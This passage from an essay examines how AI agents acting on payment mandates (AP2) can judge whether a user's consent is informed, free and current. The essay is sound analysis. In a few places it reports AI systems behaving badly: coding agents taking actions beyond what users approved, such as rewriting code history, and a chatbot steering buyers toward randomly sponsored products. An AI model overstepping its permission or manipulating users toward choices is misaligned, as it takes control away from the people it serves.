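| Review by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% (142 of 308) | about 54% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% (133 of 199) | about 40% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the prompt came, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule.

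People in all three groups felt in control. The group with standing rules also didn't differ reliably from the others in how clearly people said they understood what each decision allowed.

The approval rates in the table aren't quite comparable. In the rules group, a prompt appeared only if the person had chosen "ask", so people who had chosen "never" got no prompt to refuse. The share of extra actions stopped doesn't have this problem, and it was about 20 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group that approved everything. The difference between the rules group and the model-reviewed group was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

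Assignment was also only partly random, because Yan put all later recruits in the rules group to even out the numbers. Among the original recruits, who were assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved everything was 25 points, so the later recruits probably didn't cause it. But only 16 of those original recruits had standing rules. As in the other experiments, nobody's money or messages were at risk.

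Approving an extra action isn't necessarily a mistake. The tasks didn't include calling the airport, but many travelers would want the call, and at least 84% of each group approved it. Excluding it lowers the approval rates to about 32%, 40% and 61%, so the call doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

Some of the remaining approvals may still express real wishes. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about similar actions. People in the rules group later received prompts for 56 extra actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have tapped without thinking. The study can't establish which happened, and a receiving agent couldn't tell from a signed mandate.

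### Why open mandates are harder to understand

When Dana approves a closed mandate, she sees one camera at $47 from one shop. The worst case is the purchase on the screen.

An open mandate covers many possible purchases, but the screen shows only their limits. Dana has to imagine the possible combinations of three cameras, any price up to $50 and any moment in the next week, and then pick out the one she would like least. A mandate for "any camera from any shop for up to $50" is shorter than hers and seems simpler, but it is harder to judge because it permits thousands of purchases, including toys and broken secondhand cameras she would never think of.

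She also has to decide before she knows the facts. Yan suggests that people chose "ask" partly because they were setting a general rule without knowing which cases it would cover. Both of the private-data actions in the simulated day were extra ones, so "never" would have stopped them with no downside, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. An open mandate requires a commitment that these people avoided, as only 10 of their 140 rules let the assistant go ahead without asking.

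People may be more willing to commit to a permission when they can see what it covers. In the ConLeash trial, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions when it had a stated scope, such as one folder, compared with 13.3% when it was an ordinary "Always Allow" button covering everything a tool can do. Yan's four categories were very broad, and narrower ones might have produced fewer "ask" rules. AP2's limits on product, shop and price are well designed in this respect.

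A broad permission can later cover actions that nobody had in mind. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent search for prices in a sales folder and clicks "Always Allow". The same permission then covers a search of every personal file on the computer. In 50 real work sessions from six developers, they also found that 291 of 1,435 agent actions went beyond what the user had approved earlier, and blanket permission would have allowed all 291.

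Agents can misread a permission too. Anthropic tested the automatic check in Claude Code on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as covering the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". A receiving agent with an open mandate can easily make the same mistake, because every purchase within the limits looks like one that Dana approved.

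### Holding people to what they sign

One reply is that adults are bound by what they sign, whether or not they read it, as the café owner was by her order form. *Demystifying Legalese* (2024) mentions an online case in which a customer ticked a box to say he had read the terms, though he hadn't, and a US federal appeals court held him to the credit-card fees in them.

This reply is partly right, even as an account of what people want. Not reading is often a reasonable choice, and someone who skips the terms of a shop she trusts in effect accepts whatever such shops usually ask for. If Dana's agent has bought the right thing ten times and she approves the eleventh mandate unread, she has knowingly permitted another ordinary purchase.

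But that permission covers only what she would expect to find. The customer in the appeals case would not have expected the fees, and the ruling decided only who had to pay them.

When a user may not have read a mandate, her signature is better evidence that she wants a purchase if the purchase is close to what she would have expected without reading. For a $47 camera from a shop she likes, the receiving agent needs little evidence beyond the signature. If the agent can justify a purchase only by pointing to a term she probably never noticed, her signature is poor evidence that she wants it.

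### Signs that the user understood

The fields AP2 defines for mandates don't record how the user came to give her approval, but the agent's chat history or the provider's logs may.

Limits that Dana typed herself are among the best signs that she understood the terms. She can't enter "50" as the maximum price without knowing that there is a maximum and what it is. Ordinary people can write such limits fairly well. In the ConLeash trial, all 16 participants wrote their own limits, and the program could enforce 45 of the 48. The other three were vague, such as "don't touch my photos". But typing one limit hardly raises confidence that Dana understood the others. Wallet users check the amount and ignore the expiry, so she could type a price without noticing the deadline.

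The user's edits to the draft also clearly raise confidence that she understood the terms, especially if she corrected something the agent had filled in, since she must have read that line to disagree with it. Rejecting a first draft and approving a second is a good sign too, as long as the second fixed what she had objected to.

The time a user spends on the terms is better evidence that they didn't understand them than that they did. At 280 words a minute, a 60-word screen takes about 13 seconds to read. If Dana approved it after two seconds, confidence that she understood it should fall sharply, unless she had written the terms herself and only needed to glance at them. A long wait should raise confidence only slightly, because she may have put the phone down or read the terms without understanding them. The design with the 14.5% pass rate kept parents on the policy for at least 30 seconds,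 three times the median for plain text.

A ticked box next to "I have read and understood the terms" should leave confidence where it was, because most of the parents who failed the quiz would have ticked it. A correct answer to a specific question is worth far more. If the trusted surface asked Dana for the most this mandate could cost her and she entered $50, that raises confidence considerably. A wrong answer lowers it, and showing her the same screen again may not be enough. When Ma and colleagues let 113 parents who had failed review the material and retake the quiz, 75 improved their score but only 29 passed. (Asking again in a way that works is a matter for the decision whether to confirm.)

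The agent should also look at what else Dana approved that day. If the mandate came at the end of a long run of prompts, the agent should be less confident that she understood it, and less confident still if she approved all of them within seconds. Approvals on earlier days should raise its confidence a little if she saw what arrived and kept it, because she then knows from experience what such a mandate leads to.

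Misunderstanding one term may affect only some purchases under the mandate. Suppose Dana thought "within seven days" was the deadline for delivery, when it is the deadline for purchase, and Harbor Photo needs three days to deliver. If the agent buys the camera on the second day, it arrives before her trip and her mistake makes no difference. If the agent buys it on the sixth day, the purchase is still within the mandate, but the camera arrives after she has left. So before buying on the sixth day, the agent needs evidence that she understood the deadline, and the fact that she typed the price limit herself isn't evidence of that.

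## Judging whether the user was coerced or manipulated

Suppose Dana's brother stands beside her and threatens to hit her unless she buys him the camera. She reads the terms, understands exactly what the agent may spend, and approves the mandate herself on her own phone. Nobody has copied her key and the screen is accurate, but she doesn't want to buy a camera.

Her signature contains no trace of this. It depends only on the terms, her signing key and a random number. If the wallet drew the same random number, Dana would produce an identical signature whether she was frightened or willing. A fingerprint check doesn't help, because it confirms only that Dana is there.

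A deceived user can also produce a valid signature. Suppose a caller who claims to work for Dana's bank tells her that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one. Testing her understanding of the mandate she then signs would not reveal the deception, because she knows the amount, the date and the account number. She is mistaken about who owns the account, which no field in the mandate records.

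### What counts as coercion and manipulation

Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. If Dana's brother forces her finger onto the sensor, she hasn't approved anything. If he threatens her, she performs the action herself but has to comply to avoid harm.

Most modern discussion of threats starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his conditions. Under them, Dana's brother coerces her if he wants to keep her from refusing and tells her he will do something that makes refusing worse than agreeing, and if she believes him and doesn't refuse, partly to avoid what he threatened. The threat need not be her only reason for agreeing, since she may also like the camera.

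Harbor Photo also makes refusal unattractive, since Dana gets no camera unless she pays $47. But its proposal is an offer because it leaves her no worse off than if the shop had never made it. Her brother's proposal is a threat because he would make her worse off than she would normally be and than she has a right to be.

Not every threat invalidates consent. Kiener gives the example of a threat to break someone's windows unless she agrees to something, which may be too slight to undo a contract because she might have another way out or could claim compensation afterwards. A receiving agent doesn't have to decide where a court would draw that line. If Dana approves a purchase only because of a threat, she doesn't want the purchase, however minor the threat was.

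Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the theories into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure too weak to be coercion. None covers every case. Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which their victims notice, and requiring trickery excludes peer pressure. Several philosophers therefore count either deception or pressure as manipulation. This is the sensible choice for a mandate, since either can produce an approval that isn't really the user's own.

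Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, writes that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A fact can undo a deception, so if Dana learns that the caller doesn't work for her bank, she will stop the payment herself. But if her brother is threatening her into paying, she already knows it.

### Robbery and attacks on cryptocurrency holders

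A robber can force a phone's owner to unlock it and send money. Cryptocurrency suits him because the transfer takes minutes and nobody can reverse it. He has little reason to force the purchase of a $47 camera that would arrive at the victim's address three days later.

The industry calls such crimes "wrench attacks". The blockchain security firm CertiK (2026) verified 52 of them worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Home invasions rose from one to 20, and 33 of the 52 attacks took place in France. In March, attackers broke into a couple's home near Paris and violently forced them to transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin. CertiK notes that attackers may use a victim's own device to pass biometric checks. In that case, the bank or exchange sees a biometric match from the customer's own phone.

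CertiK puts the money involved at $124.1 million, but this includes unpaid ransom demands and funds that the authorities froze or recovered. The analysis firm Chainalysis counts thefts separately from attempts. It found that criminals had taken more than $30 million by the middle of the year, and that thefts and attempts together came to $107 million, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Only 26% of attempts led to a payment, compared with 67% in 2024.

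Both firms rely largely on attacks that became public, and many victims keep quiet. CertiK cites the French interior minister's figure of 77 incidents in France over the same six months, more than twice its own count. Even so, these crimes are rare and mostly target people criminals believe to be rich in cryptocurrency.

In about 25% to 30% of the cases Chainalysis recorded by early 2026, the attackers targeted a relative or acquaintance of the holder. The person who signs may then be alone with an uncompromised phone while someone holds her father hostage. A receiving agent that confirmed she was alone could still tell very little about whether she was being coerced.

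### Control by a partner or carer

Walter is 81, and his carer does his shopping. She has never threatened him, but she decides when he gets his meals and who visits. When she puts his tablet in front of him and says "just approve this", he approves it.

Nozick's conditions fit this case badly because nobody announces a consequence. Scott Anderson's account, which Kiener mentions, describes Walter's position better. On that account, one person coerces another by using much greater power to limit what the other can do. John Stuart Mill saw the same problem in Victorian marriage, where the law gave a wife's earnings to her husband and made her live with him. He found "some ground for regarding every act done by her as done under coercion".

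In England and Wales, the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 counts economic abuse as domestic abuse, including behavior that seriously limits a partner's ability to acquire, use or keep money. But fraud and robbery statistics mostly omit this abuse, because payments often go to ordinary shops and nobody reports them.

Coercion by a controlling carer or partner is the hardest kind for software to notice because it may have shaped the person's habits for years, whereas a robbery interrupts them. Walter's twentieth mandate looks like the nineteen before it, so an agent that judges each purchase by his history will classify it as normal.

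### Payments that victims were tricked into making

British banks have the most useful figures on deception because they separate payments made by someone else from payments that customers were tricked into making. They call the second kind authorized push payment fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, puts losses from this fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% from 2024, across 248,070 cases and 519,433 payments. Each case is one account that lost money, so failed attempts aren't counted and a person with two affected accounts counts twice.

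In the same year, criminals who got into customers' accounts through online, mobile or telephone banking took £104.4 million in 37,646 cases. Criminals therefore took more than five times as much in bank transfers by persuading account owners to send money as by breaking into their accounts. Card fraud, which totalled £594.9 million, is different because most of it comes from stolen card details. On the British figures, a receiving agent about to send a bank transfer has more reason to worry that Dana was deceived than that an impostor has her password.

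Most of the cases, 175,809, were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. These cases are the closest to Dana's camera, and their average loss was £671. Investment scams were far fewer, but their losses totalled £221.5 million.

UK Finance also classifies scams by the victim's mistake. In some, the victim means to pay a genuine payee, such as her lawyer, and a criminal redirects the money. Checking that the name matches the account can catch this. In others, including purchase and investment scams, the victim pays the person she means to pay, not realizing he is a criminal. Losses from this second kind rose by 35% to £437 million. In these cases, the mandate and the account both match the user's intention. Warnings don't help much either, because a victim who trusts the payee tends to pay anyway.

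American figures are larger but less precise:

- The FBI's complaint center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). This covers all internet crime, including break-ins in which the victim paid nobody. In the breakdown by IC3, as the center calls itself, investment fraud came to $8.6 billion, fake technical and customer support to $2.1 billion, romance fraud to $929 million and government impersonation to $797.9 million. Victims probably sent most of the money in these four groups themselves.
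- The Federal Trade Commission recorded $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains that its database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. The same loss can appear in both the FBI's total and the Commission's, so nobody should add them together.

Both American totals count what people report, whereas UK Finance counts cases that banks have confirmed. Many victims never report anything.

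Impostor scams account for $3.5 billion of the FTC's total. The FTC says some of the costliest begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, like the call to Dana. An FTC official told Quartz (2026) that victims move all their money, including retirement accounts, because they think they are protecting it. If an agent asked such a victim whether she really wanted the transfer, she would sincerely say yes.

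### Screens designed to get a yes

A company can also manipulate users through the design of a screen. Common methods, which designers call dark patterns, include a countdown that restarts when it reaches zero, a box ticked in advance for an extra service, and a refusal button labelled "No, I don't care about my safety".

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns by offering a representative sample of Americans the same fictitious data protection plan. On a neutral screen, 11.3% accepted. Mild dark patterns, such as a highlighted "accept" button, raised that to 25.8%, and aggressive ones that made declining slow and tiresome raised it to 41.9%. So more than half of the people who accepted under mild dark patterns would probably have declined on the neutral screen.

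AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the terms and obtain consent, but a surface can do both and still push the user toward approval. Dana's provider designs the screen and may earn a commission on each sale. It could preset the price limit to $80 and leave Dana to lower it.

A designer who fills in a price to raise Dana's limit can't excuse it by saying that every screen needs some starting value and so influences people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to shove his rival out of the door. An empty price field would also have some effect on Dana, but it wouldn't be there to raise her limit.

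### An adviser that also drafts the mandate

Dana may not know which camera she wants until she has talked to an AI system. If the same system then drafts the mandate, it has influenced both her wishes and the record of them.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how much a chatbot can change what people choose. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot to find a product. The researchers had randomly marked one product in five as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. When the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, people chose them 26.8% of the time, which wasn't reliably more than with the search page. When it argued for them, the share rose to 55.5%, even though each had a "Sponsored" label and participants were told beforehand that some products would be promoted. Without the label and the notice,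 the share was only slightly higher. The standard errors imply about 400 people in each of these groups.

Assuming the chatbot's sales talk drove nobody away from a sponsored product, about half of the people who chose one after the sales talk would have chosen something else if the chatbot had only listed the sponsored product first.

The philosopher Moti Gorin calls influence manipulative when it "deliberately fails to track reasons". Chance decided which products were sponsored, so the chatbot's praise had nothing to do with their quality. This seems a clear case of manipulation, rather than the ordinary persuasion of a good salesperson. The manipulation did less harm than a scam, though, because the participants received a real product and some may have been just as happy with it.

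Comparing the mandate with the user's own words works well for catching a mandate that is too broad, but poorly for detecting manipulation. Dana may write "get me the Lumo, fifty dollars tops" only because the chatbot has just recommended the Lumo. The agent should look at what she wanted before the first recommendation. If she began with "something small for hiking" and the Lumo is heavy, the agent should be less confident that the choice is her own. It should be less confident still if the provider earns money from the Lumo, and a "Sponsored" label does little to change that.

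If the receiving agent also advised the user, it will have trouble detecting its own bias, but it can still check whether it mentioned the alternatives and whether its arguments came from the seller.

### How the law divides the cases

English contract law lets people undo agreements made under duress. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1976), one businessman threatened to have another murdered. The Privy Council held that the victim could undo the agreement if the threats were one of his reasons for signing, even if he might have signed without them.

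Undue influence covers the abuse of trust or dependence and does not require a threat. *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) dealt with wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. The House of Lords held that a bank taking such security must take steps to ensure the wife understands the risk. The bank can normally rely on a solicitor's confirmation that he has explained the transaction to her at a meeting without her husband.

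In both situations the contract stands until the victim sets it aside. If the pressure came from a third person, such as Dana's brother, the shop can normally keep the sale unless it knew of the pressure or had reason to suspect it.

American payments law divides these cases differently. Regulation E, the rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, treats a transfer as unauthorized if somebody other than the consumer made it without her authority. Under the official commentary, a cash machine withdrawal is also unauthorized if somebody forced her to make it, for example at gunpoint, even if she made it herself. The commentary doesn't explicitly include forced payments from a phone, although the argument for including them is strong. A transfer is also unauthorized if a thief obtains her card or password by robbery or fraud and makes the transfer himself. But if he tricks her into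 sending the money herself, the rule generally doesn't protect her.

In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a customer's payment instructions were valid even though fraudsters had tricked her into giving them. In 2018 the fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping the authorities with an investigation and keeping their savings safe. She told Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and she confirmed the transfer when the bank checked with her. A bank has to carry out its customer's clear instruction promptly, and a third party's lies don't change that if the bank doesn't know of them. The court left her a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

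Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many such victims anyway, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money within the scheme's scope. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

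Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent review found the policy had reduced fraud losses in its first year. UK Finance's total still rose in 2025, but it includes payments that the scheme doesn't cover. The scheme covers only payments within the UK of up to £85,000, while UK Finance also counts larger payments and those sent abroad. Philipp's payments were over the limit and went abroad, so the scheme still wouldn't cover them today.

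These answers differ because each rule settles a different dispute. Duress and undue influence determine whether one party can hold another to a bargain, so the outcome depends on what the stronger party did or knew. Regulation E divides losses between a bank and its customer according to who made the transfer, though its commentary makes an exception for force. *Philipp* held that a bank had promised to follow its customer's orders, and left regulators and Parliament to decide who should bear such losses. The reimbursement rules then placed most of them on payment firms, partly to give those firms a reason to stop fraud. The rules do not deny that the customer authorized the payment.

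The court in *Philipp* reasoned from a bank's duty to pay when its customer tells it to. The case is weaker support for an AI agent that treats a valid mandate as sufficient reason to buy, because an open mandate usually permits the agent to buy without obliging it to buy at once. The court also kept an older duty for cases where someone acting for the customer gives the instruction. If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that this person is defrauding the customer, it must check with the customer before paying. An AI agent that receives a mandate from other software is in much the same position as that bank.

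### The charge of paternalism

An agent that looks for duress can itself cause harm. To notice a phone call or a visitor, it would need access to Dana's call log, microphone or location, and almost none of what it collected would relate to fraud. A controlling partner who knew her passcode could read it all. Adults are also entitled to make rash or secret payments without explaining them to an agent. In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that a person "cannot rightfully be compelled to do or forbear" for his own good.

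Mill's principle protects decisions that people have really made. He lets others reason with a person, persuade him and entreat him, and in some cases he also allows force. If a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Someone moving her savings to a "safe" account is like the man who doesn't know about the bridge, since she is trying to protect the money she is giving away. Someone who buys a risky coin knowing the odds has in effect already been warned.

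Under the Banking Protocol scheme, British bank staff learn to spot signs that a criminal may have targeted a customer, and they can call the police. UK Finance reports 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, £58.8 million saved and 136 arrests. In one case, a couple had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and came back to the branch to get another £15,000. The roofers had followed them there and were waiting outside in their van. A cashier could learn that by asking, but an agent would see only a second payment to a payee the couple had paid before.

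Most scammers are nowhere near the branch, so the small number of arrests doesn't mean the other calls were mistakes. But some customers presumably had to explain a legitimate payment to a police officer, and the figures don't show how many.

This reply deals with paternalism better than with privacy. An agent can limit the intrusion by using only the conversation, mandate and payment details it already has, plus whatever the provider's fraud checks report. It will then miss some coerced users, but for a $47 camera that is a reasonable tradeoff for leaving Dana's microphone off.

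It should also not treat old age as a warning sign. AARP's *New FBI Report* says that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties. But older people often have more savings to lose, and most of their payments are ones they want to make. Questioning every payment would insult them and catch few scams.

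### Signs of pressure or deception

The mandate won't show whether the user was coerced or manipulated unless the wallet offers a duress signal, such as a second PIN. The agent has to rely on the circumstances, and each of the usual signs has innocent explanations.

**Haste.** Criminals leave their victims little time to think or consult anybody, and investment scammers often claim that an offer is about to end. But real sales end too, and people buy train tickets on the platform, so haste alone should only slightly lower confidence that the user acted freely. It should count for more if the deadline comes from whoever will get the money and the agent can't confirm it. A deadline that Dana set herself three days ago is no cause for concern.

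A user's own wish for secrecy should hardly change the agent's confidence that she is acting freely. If Dana writes "don't tell my partner", she may be buying a birthday present, or she may be putting money aside to leave him, in which case an alert that he could see would put her in danger. The agent's confidence should fall sharply if somebody else told her to keep quiet, and above all if they told her to lie to her bank, because genuine banks and police officers don't ask for that.

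**A first-time payee** lowers confidence very little when the shop is well known and the payment is by card, since every shop is new to a customer once. A stranger who wants a bank transfer is more worrying. UK Finance notes that scammers often persuade buyers to avoid a marketplace's secure payment option and send a transfer instead. If the seller asked the buyer to switch in this way, confidence should fall sharply.

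**A familiar payee** clearly raises confidence only if Dana received what she paid for last time. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average, often small ones at first, so by the fifth payment the scammer looks like a familiar payee too.

People talk on the phone while they shop, so a live call during an ordinary purchase should barely affect confidence that the user is acting freely. A call from an unknown number during a large transfer to a new account should lower it sharply, because this is how a "safe account" scam usually looks. A remote session should lower confidence more than a call does, since the other person may be operating the device. It should lower confidence even for modest payments, unless Dana often gets help this way from someone she knows, as a father might from his daughter.

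Moving an unusually large share of the user's money can be a sign of coercion or manipulation. House purchases and new savings accounts can also involve moving that much, but users normally discuss those for weeks first. A transfer that empties several accounts within an hour of first being mentioned should greatly lower confidence that the user authorized it freely.

A stranger has little reason to threaten or deceive Dana into buying a camera that will be sent to her usual address from a shop that accepts returns, so these details raise confidence that she acted freely. A new address lowers that confidence only slightly, because people send gifts. If the address is her brother's and she has never mentioned wanting to give him anything, confidence should fall a little further, though a birthday gift is still far more likely than a threat from him.

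If Dana explains in her own words what the camera is for, and her explanation fits what she said last week, that should raise confidence that she is not being coerced or manipulated. A plain "yes, go ahead" during the suspicious call adds almost nothing, because the caller may have told her what to answer. Clicking past a warning adds nothing, since people who trust a scammer also do that.

Several of these signs together are much stronger evidence than any one of them, provided they don't share an innocent cause. Moving house, for example, can explain a hurried and very large payment to a new payee. If none appear, the agent can be somewhat more confident that no stranger is pressing or deceiving the user. But it learns almost nothing about whether someone in Walter's position is being coerced or manipulated, because his carer has no need to hurry him and always uses the same shops.

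## Checking whether the user still wants the action

Dana can use her own key, read an accurate screen, understand the terms and agree freely on Monday, yet by Thursday she may no longer want the camera. Kaushik describes AP2's mandates as a "durable record of consent", but the record will last even if she changes her mind.

A mandate can go stale in five ways:

- Dana changes her mind. She decides that her phone takes good enough pictures.
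- Her circumstances change. The camera was a present for her nephew, and his grandparents have just bought him one. Dana may not have thought about the mandate since.
- She cancels the mandate, but the news doesn't reach the agent that is about to buy.
- An earlier purchase under the mandate succeeded, and the agent doesn't know.
- Dana dies, or loses the capacity to make decisions of this kind.

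An expiry date limits the harm from all five but doesn't help the agent detect any of them. The agent can find an earlier purchase in receipts and a cancellation in a list of revoked mandates. It learns of a change of mind or circumstances only if Dana or someone else happens to mention it.

### Expiry dates and the cost of waiting

AP2 recommends short expiry periods but doesn't require an expiry date. One of its samples lasts an hour, while another, in the full documentation, lets an agent reuse a payment mandate once a month, up to 12 times.

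To see how much the length matters, suppose that on any given day there is a 0.5% chance that Dana stops wanting a purchase she has approved, and that she doesn't start wanting it again. After t days, the probability that the mandate is unwanted is

1 − 0.995^t

| Time since approval | Probability that the mandate is unwanted |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02% |
| 3 days | 1.5% |
| 7 days | 3.4% |
| 30 days | 14% |
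| 1 year | 84% |

The 0.5% is invented, so the rows are useful mainly for comparison with each other. If the true daily rate is low and fairly steady, a mandate is hundreds of times more likely to be stale after 30 days than after an hour.

Real wishes don't fade steadily, though. People often have second thoughts within hours of deciding, and some wishes end on a known date. If Dana wants the camera for next week's trip, the probability that she still wants it stays high until the last day Harbor Photo can deliver in time, then drops sharply. A good expiry date depends on the purpose of the purchase, which the agent can ask about when it drafts the mandate.

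Very short periods are also a problem because they require so many approvals. To cover a week with one-hour mandates, Dana would have to approve the same camera 168 times, and people who get that many requests often stop reading them.

### Duplicate purchases

Suppose the agent orders the $47 camera and the connection drops before Harbor Photo's receipt arrives. The agent's software registers an error and, as is routine, tries again. If both orders go through, Dana gets two cameras. Engineers call this a replay, whether an attacker or a faulty retry causes it.

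Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, examined replays in AP2. The team, from eBay, built a program that sits between agents and shops and adds two checks to the usual ones:

- Context binding. The mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope. The program computes the same hash from the incoming request and rejects the request if the two differ.
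- Single use. Each mandate contains a number that no other mandate has. The program stores the number when it first appears and rejects any request that repeats it. Looking the number up and storing it happen in one step, so two simultaneous requests can't both pass.

In a simulation, a checker that looked only at the signature and expiry date stopped none of the attacks. With a single-use check and context binding added, it stopped all of them and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The single-use check alone stopped repeated orders but not mandates that an attacker had redirected to another shop or task. Context binding alone stopped the redirected mandates but not the repeated orders.

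The 0% and 100% results follow almost directly from the design, since a checker that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect a repeat. The simulation is better evidence that the checks add little overhead and that neither can replace the other.

The paper dates from February 2026 and concerns version 0.1 of AP2. That version itself listed two of the relevant risks: matching a mandate to the right merchant, and the delay between issuing a payment token and using it. It left support for purchases in the user's absence to a later release. Google added that support in version 0.2, published on April 28, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

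Version 0.2 removes most of the context gap by tying each closed mandate to one checkout and each open mandate to one agent's key. Someone who finds Dana's closed mandate in a log file can't use it for a different order.

Version 0.2 of AP2 does less to ensure that a mandate is used only once. The shopping agent is still mainly responsible for this, although AP2 requires the receipts to be protected from the agent's language model and suggests that fixed code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Banks and card networks must count earlier purchases only under a recurring mandate, because they can't evaluate its limits otherwise. A bank could therefore follow every compulsory rule in version 0.2 and still pay for two cameras under Dana's mandate.

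When the connection drops and no receipt arrives, Dana's agent should therefore ask Harbor Photo whether the order exists before it tries again.

A single-use check ensures that Dana's mandate leads to at most one purchase, but it doesn't establish that she still wants it. If her nephew already has his camera, the first order under her mandate still passes both of the eBay team's checks.

### Status lists and live checks

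Version 0.2 advises agent providers to let users manage their active mandates and to notify them while the agent works. It doesn't define how a bank or a shop would learn that Dana has canceled a mandate in the app, and her signature stays mathematically valid after she does.

Issuers of digital credentials have the same problem when, for example, a driver loses a license. A common solution is a status list. The issuer gives each credential a position in a row of bits and publishes the row as a signed file. A bit is 0 while the credential is valid and 1 once the issuer has revoked it. A list for a million mandates takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. Checkers download the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential they are checking.

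An AP2 mandate can carry any field from the credential format that AP2 builds on, including an optional field for a status list. A provider could therefore make its mandates revocable today, but AP2 has no instruction for checkers to consult the list.

Even a checker that looks for cancellations can get an outdated answer, because it keeps a copy of the list for some time to save traffic. If it downloads a new copy every 12 hours and Dana cancels just after a download, it will accept her mandate for almost another 12 hours. The agent could instead query the provider immediately before each purchase. That gives a fresher answer, but the provider sees when and where Dana shops, and a failure of its server blocks every purchase.

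How often to check is an open question for AI agents in general. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. The research problems it lists include when a one-time certification is enough, when an agent needs continuous assurance, and who may suspend or revoke an approval. These questions are about approving the agent itself, but a mandate raises the same ones on a smaller scale.

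Checking the revocation list more often only shortens the delay between the user revoking the mandate and the agent finding out. If the user has changed their mind but hasn't revoked the mandate, even an up-to-date list will still show a 0 for it, meaning "not revoked".

### Cancellations that get lost on the way

Dana's request to stop may have to pass through several agents. Suppose her shopping agent uses a second agent to watch prices, and that agent uses a third, run by another company, to place orders. When Dana tells the shopping agent to stop, the message has to go through the second agent to reach the third. In a longer chain with four steps, if each step independently has a 95% chance of delivering the message in time, it gets all the way through only about 81% of the time.

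A cancellation can get lost if an agent is offline or between tasks, or if it started a helper and kept no record of it. The cancellation may also reach an agent as plain text, which a language model then leaves out of its summary for the next agent. Even if every agent relays the cancellation correctly, this takes time, and the order may go out before it arrives.

*Agent Governance Protocol*, a paper from the banking standards network BIAN, criticizes AP2 because when payment processors keep lists of approved agents, someone has to remove a compromised agent from each list by hand, and the agent keeps running until then. BIAN is promoting its own alternative, and the paper uses terms from AP2 version 0.1, an older design. Still, keeping a separate list at every company is bound to delay removal.

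Newer proposals also accept some delay. *AAP* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers agents that work across several organizations. It provides for revocation "within a bounded interval", so a canceled permission could still work until the interval ends.

As a safeguard, AP2 ties each open mandate to one agent's key, so the other agents in the chain can't complete a purchase on their own. If Dana's cancellation reaches the program that controls that key, no new purchase can follow, even if the price-watching agent never receives the cancellation. But the program can't recall anything it has already released, such as a permit that still has effect after its date.

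### How authority ends in law

Courts dealt with outdated authority long before computers existed. A merchant might send an agent overseas to buy goods, then die while the agent was at sea. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the US rules on people who act for others, covers these cases in sections 3.06 to 3.11. It treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent, so the rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is a good one because human agents can also act on outdated instructions.

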